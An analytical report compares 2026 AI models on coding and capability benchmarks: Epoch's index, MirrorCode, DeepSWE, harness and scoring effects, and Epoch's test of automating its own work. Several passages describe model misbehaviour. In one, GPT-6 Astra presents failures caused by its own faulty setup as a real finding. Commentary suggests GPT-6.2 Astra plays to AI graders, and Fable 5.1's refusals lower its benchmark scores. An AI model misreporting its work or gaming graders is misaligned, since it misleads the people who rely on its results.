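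DeepSWE and FrontierCode are closer to a software developer's daily work. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the startup Datacurve built DeepSWE from 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects and five programming languages. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the model has to build new features, which takes more code than the bug fixes in older tests. Before Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the first version of DeepSWE with 70%, 16 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

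SWE-bench Verified is one of the older tests of bug repair. The model gets the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem, edits the code, and passes if the project's own tests succeed. Epoch removes the later history of the project so that the model can't look up the human solution.

### Epoch's verdict on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch's reviews of benchmark quality rate SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are faulty, even though 93 software developers helped select them and three people checked each one. That would be between 24 and 48 of the 484 tasks that Epoch uses. Faulty tasks barely lower a weak model's score, since it would have failed many of them anyway. But two very strong models may differ on little except the faulty tasks, and the higher score may then go to the model that happens to guess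 what a badly written test expects.

Terminal-Bench 2.0, the version in Epoch's index, was prepared more carefully. *Every Benchmark is Broken* reports that the developers spent an average of three hours of human review on each task, but the essay still examines the benchmark for any faults they missed.

### MirrorCode and WeirdML

In MirrorCode, a model has to rebuild a whole program without seeing the original source code or going online. The model can run the original program and read its documentation. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

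Epoch AI's leaderboard uses 15 medium and large programs, each of which the model rebuilds in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. The model gets three attempts at each of these 30 tasks, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. A rebuild counts as solved only if its output exactly matches the original's on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the model, so it can't pass by storing the expected answers in a table.

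The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes how Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and over 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimated that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks. The largest runs cost far more, one of them $2,600. Mantell and Stewart pointed out that many other coding benchmarks stop a model after it has spent about $1 to $10 on a task. Those benchmarks therefore show little about work on this scale.

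WeirdML is much shorter and mainly tests a narrower skill, choosing a suitable machine learning method. A model writes programs that learn from small, strange datasets. One task is to predict who won a chess game between beginners from a list of moves, sometimes with the last move missing. WeirdML lets the model submit five programs per attempt and shows it the accuracy and any error messages after each of the first four. Each program must finish within two minutes on one modest graphics card. Each attempt is scored by its best accuracy, and the final score is an average over 17 tasks.

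### Which results pulled Astra down

Early readers of Epoch's leaderboard noticed that Astra scored below Fable 5 on MirrorCode. MirrorCode is the most likely cause of Astra's lower SWE-ECI, because OpenAI reported higher scores for Astra than for Fable 5.1 on DeepSWE and FrontierCode. The older tests in the index probably had less influence, since the best models solve most of the tasks in them.

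The index's formula can be used to estimate how large the MirrorCode deficit would have to be to explain the gap between Astra and Fable 5.1. Suppose that a SWE-ECI depends on three benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 167 and a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 50% on all three gets a SWE-ECI of 167. A second model that scores 50% on two of them and 28% on the third averages 42.7%, and its best fit is 164. Falling 22 percentage points behind on one benchmark is therefore enough to produce the whole three-point gap. On MirrorCode, that is a little over three of the 15 programs.

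This figure rises to about 31 points on MirrorCode if Astra was 6.7 points ahead on DeepSWE and 2.4 on FrontierCode, as OpenAI reported. With six benchmarks instead of three, even a 22-point deficit would lower Astra's SWE-ECI by only about 1.5 points.

MirrorCode could explain the gap by itself only if Astra did much worse on it than Fable 5.1. Astra scored below Fable 5, but that doesn't establish how it compares with Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5 on some of OpenAI's tests. MirrorCode seems more likely to have been one of several causes. Epoch takes its DeepSWE and FrontierCode results from outside leaderboards, where Astra's advantage may have been smaller than in OpenAI's table. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 68% for Astra on DeepSWE, six points below OpenAI's figure and four points below the 72% Artificial Analysis measured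 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two answers from Artificial Analysis

That article came out on 9 September, six days after the launch, and its scores differ considerably from the firm's earlier ones. The table shows both sets of scores and the September costs. All results are for the models' highest effort levels.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding index at launch | 67 | 70 |
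| Coding index on 9 September | 62 | 62 |
| General index at launch | 61.2 | 65.7 |
| General index on 9 September | 53 | 53 |
| Cost per coding task | $7.09 | about $12 |
| Cost per task on the general index | $3.26 | $7.63 |
| Output tokens per task on the general index | 27,000 | 78,000 |

The models had not changed in those six days, so the shift must have come from the tests or the way the firm ran them. In the revised coding index, Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 62% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about code) and 68% on DeepSWE. Its index score of 62 is the plain average of these results. With so few tests, each one has a large effect on the index. Astra's lead over Sol grew from two points to seven with the revision, and its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 19 percentage points.

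The general index changed even more. Astra's lead over Sol was only 0.3 points at launch but six points on the revised index. Of the nine tests Artificial Analysis later listed in the general index, only Terminal-Bench 4.0 and FrontierCode are clearly about code, so Fable 5.1's original lead there and the later tie are both weak evidence about software engineering.

Astra's cost advantage is easier to establish. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same prices per token for Fable 5.1 and Astra, so Fable 5.1 costs more per task mainly because it uses more tokens. On the general index, output tokens cost about $1.35 per task for Astra and $3.90 for Fable 5.1. Most of the remaining cost is for input, which builds up because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step.

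A company choosing between two models that do equally well on its own code would therefore have good reason to prefer Astra. It could save more by lowering the effort level. On a later version of Artificial Analysis's general index, Astra took 19.2 minutes per task at its highest setting and 8.0 minutes two settings lower, with a score only two points lower. Epoch's index does not account for cost or time.

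### The choice of benchmarks

OpenAI and Epoch partly measured different things. Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Astra had one of its best results, is not in Epoch's index, and OpenAI's announcement has no MirrorCode score. The revision at Artificial Analysis removed a three-point lead in less than a week, which is direct evidence that such choices matter.

Adding Terminal-Bench 4.0 to the index would still not have put Astra ahead. Artificial Analysis also ran this test for its general index, and Astra scored 59% on it to Fable 5.1's 52%. With a slope of 0.1, seven percentage points in the middle of the curve correspond to just under three points of capability. Because the test would be one of six similar ones, adding it would improve Astra's position relative to Fable 5.1 by about half a point. Using OpenAI's figures for the test, which are only 2.1 percentage points apart, would have even less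 effect. The gap would close only if Epoch replaced several benchmarks, or if it dropped MirrorCode and Astra had in fact lost the most ground there.

Neither selection of benchmarks is obviously right. Epoch chose its benchmarks before seeing Astra's results, which is a good reason to trust its selection more than a list OpenAI published to sell Astra. But Epoch's selection keeps changing. In July 2026 alone, Mantell and Stewart announced 13 additions to Epoch's collection, seven of which also counted towards the index.

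### Harnesses and prompts

The same model can get very different coding scores depending on the harness, the software that runs it during a test. Epoch found that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. When Epoch improved its harness for that test in February 2026, models' scores rose significantly.

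A harness can reverse the order of two companies' models. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) collected results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 83.4%. In the harness that Anthropic used, GPT-5.5 scored about 81% and Fable 5 84.3%. Each company's model led in its own figures, and the gap between the models shifted by almost eight percentage points. Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, measured by OpenAI, could easily be due to the harness too, though Artificial Analysis found a larger lead on that test.

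For FrontierCode, OpenAI also gave Astra extra instructions to avoid unrelated changes and needless test files, follow the project's conventions, and aim for clean code that the project could accept. OpenAI said in a footnote that these instructions resemble part of what Astra normally receives in Codex, its coding tool, and that nobody had optimised them for the test. The footnote applies only to Astra's scores. If the other models had no such instructions, the comparison that gives Astra a 2.4-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the main version is not fair.

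Fable 5.1's safety refusals can also lower its scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers of its predecessor could either pass a refused task to an older Claude model or count it as a failure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1, older models supplied about 4% of the output on the general index. If Fable 5.1 refused 4% of DeepSWE's tasks and the tester counted every refusal as a failure, it could lose up to four points, more than half of its DeepSWE deficit to Astra. It probably refuses ordinary programming tasks less often than that.

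MirrorCode avoids most of these differences because Epoch runs every model in the same simple harness, but that harness may not suit every model equally well. When a model's working memory fills up during a long job, the harness summarises the earlier work, which is called compaction. OpenAI warned that these summaries can lose details, such as why an attempted repair failed, and gave Astra a new feature in Codex that keeps notes and lets it search its earlier work. Astra apparently didn't have this feature on MirrorCode, where a run can last for days.

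In Artificial Analysis's tests, Astra ran in Codex and was three points behind Fable 5.1 at launch and level with it after the revision. If an unsuitable harness were the main reason for Astra's lower SWE-ECI, it should have come first in those tests. Harnesses can clearly hide or reverse small differences, but these results give little reason to think that Epoch's harness unfairly disadvantaged Astra.

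### Chance

A SWE-ECI is based on few benchmarks, so its 90% interval is likely to be wider than that of a general score. If each model's score has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the interval would be about eight points wide. With that standard deviation and independent errors, a three-point lead gives Fable 5.1 about an 80% chance of really being ahead. Shared errors in the benchmarks' difficulties would raise that probability, as they do for the general index.

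MirrorCode also adds considerable uncertainty. Each model makes 90 attempts, but these cover only 15 programs, with six attempts at each, and a model that succeeds at a program in Go will often succeed in Ada too. If solve rates typically differ by 40 percentage points between programs, an average over 15 programs has a standard error of about ten points. A comparison of two models is somewhat more precise because both attempt the same programs.

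Astra's best result against Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table, a lead of 6.7 percentage points on DeepSWE, is no more certain. The lead amounts to seven or eight of the 113 tasks. With one independent run per model, it is only about 1.1 standard errors, although repeated runs on the same tasks would make it more reliable. Chance could therefore explain either company's lead on a single test.

### A difference in skill

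Chance is a less convincing explanation of the SWE-ECI gap because Fable 5.1's extra three points fit an earlier pattern. In May 2026, before anyone had compared Fable 5.1 with Astra, Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude did better at software engineering than expected from their general scores.

A test by the security company Endor Labs also supports a small advantage for Fable 5.1. It measured how often the models' code worked and how often it was secure, again with each model in its own company's tool. Endor Labs' *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* reports that Astra improved on Sol by around 14 points on both measures, overtook Opus 5 and closed most of the gap with Fable 5.1. Endor Labs found no sign that Astra had memorised solutions but still had doubts about whether the Claude models had, so the real gap may be smaller.

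In September, Fable 5.1 was probably slightly better at the kinds of software work in Epoch's index, and Astra was probably better at command-line jobs. This would reconcile most of the results, including Astra's lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in tests by both OpenAI and Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's broader claim has much less support because it depends on treating command-line jobs and a private test as representative of software engineering.

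One possible reason for such a difference is that Astra tends to finish in fewer steps. On a set of office tasks from 44 occupations, Artificial Analysis counted an average of 24 turns per task for Astra, 45 for Sol, and 60 for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Astra's rating there was also about 45 points lower than Sol's, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. Stopping early saves money, but it could lower Astra's score on MirrorCode, where a single wrong character in the output makes a rebuild fail. But Astra took longer than Sol or Fable 5.1 on the Endor Labs test, which is evidence against this explanation.

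## October to December 2026: newer models pass GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra held sole first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about two weeks. By about 2 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had passed it.

| Date in 2026 | Top of the index | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | GPT-6 Astra, 166 | 166 |
| About 2 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 167 | at most 167 |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 169 |
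| About 10 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | 169 |
| About 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, 174 | 169 |

In late October, the top five models, from three companies, were within three points of each other. Mantell and Stewart listed OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 168, just behind the two leaders, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166. The models' prices differed far more than their scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's launch price, for a score one point lower.

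GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 174 is more provisional than the others because Epoch based it only on benchmarks that Epoch runs itself. At least four of those test mathematics, and two are clearly about software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra has the same strengths as its predecessor, this mix probably raises its score slightly, although near-perfect mathematics scores have little effect on the index. Results from outside leaderboards could still change the score.

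### Astra's revision from 166 to 169

Astra's score rose by three points between Lee's comparison in September and the October newsletter, and Epoch gave no reason. Most of the rise must have come after 2 October, because Astra still scored below Opus 5.5's 167 on that date.

Epoch's new statistical method is unlikely to have caused the change, because Epoch announced it on 4 November, when Astra had already been at 169 for at least twelve days. Epoch could have switched methods before the announcement, but new results or new benchmarks fit the dates better.

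New results for Astra alone can't fully explain the changes either, because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each rose by two points. The published scores are rounded, so a published rise of three points could be anywhere between two and four, and a rise of two anywhere between one and three. All three models may therefore have risen by the same amount.

A refit can stretch the whole scale by changing the estimated distance between the two anchor models. If every distance above GPT-5's 150 grew by the same percentage, somewhere between 12% and 18%, that would account for all three models' new scores, allowing for rounding. Results for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out on 13 October, may have contributed to such a stretch.

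The extra three points therefore probably aren't evidence that Astra was better than Epoch first thought. Its lead over Fable 5.1 grew from two points to three, which could also be due to rounding.

### The jump to 174

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174, six points above the roughly 168 projected by Epoch's earlier trend of 14 points a year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Epoch fitted that trend to the data of 1 September, before the October revision. If the revision stretched the scale by 12% to 18%, 174 on the November scale corresponds to 170 or 171 on the September one. Fable 5.2 would then be two or three points above the trend, well inside its 90% range.

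Scores from the same set of data are safer to compare. In November, Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of Astra and Opus 5.5. None of the record-holders from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 had beaten the previous record by more than 3.1 points. A five-point gain would have taken about four months at the earlier pace, but Fable 5.2 came out a little over two months after Astra. Fable 5.2 was therefore an unusually large step, even without the inflated comparison with the trend.

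In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Fable 5.2 showed minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large gains on others. One of the large gains was on the Remote Labor Index, which gives models real freelance projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, compared with about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

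A model with a profile like this can rise sharply on the ECI, because large gains on a few hard tests count for much more than small gains on saturated ones. The score of 174 therefore depends on a small number of benchmarks.

GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same score about a week later, so Fable 5.2's score is less likely to be the result of a lucky run. Both scores could still be too high if Epoch has overestimated the difficulty of the hardest tests. Two models are also too few to show that progress has sped up.

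Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are both more capable than the models they replaced and cost 20% less, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

### Strengths and weaknesses of the newer models

In September, OpenAI's best model led in mathematics and Anthropic's led in software engineering. Anthropic's lead in software engineering seems to have lasted. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, built a benchmark called GDPx from 206 tasks in 11 fields where it expects advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, finance, biology and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

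This result is much the same as Epoch's for the original Astra, but it comes from different tasks and testers. The evidence is still fairly thin, because an even split would leave only about 19 tasks for software engineering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* was again more flattering, advertising better coding and a cleaner code style.

The mathematical half is harder to judge. Claude's old weakness in mathematics was already hard to see in Fable 5's June results. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 and its sister model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. This takes a good deal of mathematics, but it is also a kind of programming, so Claude's usual strength in software may have helped.

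In science, neither company is clearly ahead. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research at a computer, and second to Fable 5.2 on the hardest part of CritPt, a physics reasoning test. On the firm's general index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra but was still behind Fable 5.2. On the ECI, however, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are level.

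Claude models also used to stand out at operating a computer, but OpenAI has at least caught up on one test, Epoch's SpireClimb benchmark. In it, a model plays the card-based video game Slay the Spire for long stretches without help, by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart reported that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none.

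The game is nearly ten years old, so the models' training data probably included a lot about it. Astra also won 35% of its runs at the hardest level of the 2026 sequel, though that level is easier than the original's. The best human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the original's hardest level and 95% at the sequel's. Astra's results make it less plausible that its low score on MirrorCode, where models rebuild whole programs, came from a general difficulty with long tasks.

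The companies were tied in cybersecurity in October, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at a Cyber ECI of 171, though Mantell and Stewart warned that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

### A stricter rule for subject scores

Until at least 17 November, a model needed results on two benchmarks in a subject to get a score there, however high or low those results were. By 5 December, Epoch AI required at least two results between 5% and 95%, after adjusting for guessing and faulty questions. The general index has a stricter rule of four results between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI sets these limits to avoid noisy scores, because near either end of a benchmark's curve one or two mistakes can change the estimate a great deal.

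Under the rule, Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 no longer counts towards the minimum. The test has 41 problems, so a model scores below 95% only if it gets at least three wrong. Astra got one wrong. Fable 5.1 got five wrong, so its score still counts.

Under the new rule, Astra keeps its Math-ECI only if it makes enough mistakes on two other mathematics benchmarks. It is unlikely to do so on the school-level tests. The best candidates are ProofBench and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, where it would need to make about 15 mistakes in 295 problems. If it made fewer, Astra would lose its Math-ECI even though it set the mathematics record.

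A ranking by subject could therefore leave out the best models in that subject, and readers might assume nobody had tested them. Leaving them out is still better than giving them a precise-looking score based on two nearly perfect results. The lasting solution is harder tests, but some tests are too hard. Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős would be too low to qualify even if Epoch added that benchmark to the index.

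### Epoch's test on its own work

Epoch's test of AI models on its own daily work grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, the lead author of the paper behind the ECI. He tried to automate his job, and the AI systems he used failed every task. Epoch later expanded the experiment into a set of tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account.

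Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first round in October. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would be willing to hand a task over to a model that met 100%.

A score of 65% is further from that goal than it sounds, because the missing requirements were often the hard ones. In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The conclusion of such an experiment is worthless even though most of the steps may be correct. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from and still produced a chart cluttered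 with information.

The second round came out on 17 November. Hong tested six recent models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have fixed these weaknesses.

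GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October. Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher, although it and GPT-6.2 Astra were level on the ECI.

### Why the two results differ

Chance probably doesn't explain a gap of 17 points. Suppose the second round had about as many tasks as the first round's eleven, and the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across tasks. The average difference would then have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 would be unusual for two equally good models.

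Hong and colleagues attribute such discrepancies more generally to benchmarks consisting mostly of tasks that are easy to grade. The models in their first round did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst where they had to use judgement. The ECI is based almost entirely on well-defined tasks, so two models can score equally well on it even if one is much better at working out what a colleague wants.

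This matches a common complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was poor at understanding what the user had asked for. He also thought it was good at producing what an AI grader would like, and would lose that advantage when people do the grading. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the launch that the company still had work to do to make the new models pleasant to work with.

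Human graders do sometimes prefer OpenAI's models, however. Artificial Analysis has people rate interactive 3D scenes that models build, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271. If the scale works like chess ratings, people would prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's scene about 57% of the time. A 3D scene is easier to judge by eye than a research report, which can look good and still draw the wrong conclusion.

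The ECI was more informative when models' scores were further apart. Open-weight models, which rank lower on the index, did poorly in Epoch's first round even on well-defined tasks. The index seems to be a reasonable guide to which models are worth trying for such work, but a poor one for choosing between two top models.

Epoch's test reflects the standards of a small research organisation with strong views about charts and evidence, so a model could fail it with work that many companies would accept. The test also allows only one attempt. New employees usually get comments on a first draft, and a model that did badly alone might do well with the same help.

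The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the first round's results came out, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If Epoch removes every task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always make AI look unready, however much of the original work AI has taken over.

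Other employers might rank the models differently. On GDPx, whose tasks come from 14 partners that specialise in different fields, GPT-6.2 Astra finished ahead of Fable 5.2. The 17-point gap may therefore owe as much to the kind of work Epoch does as to differences between the models.
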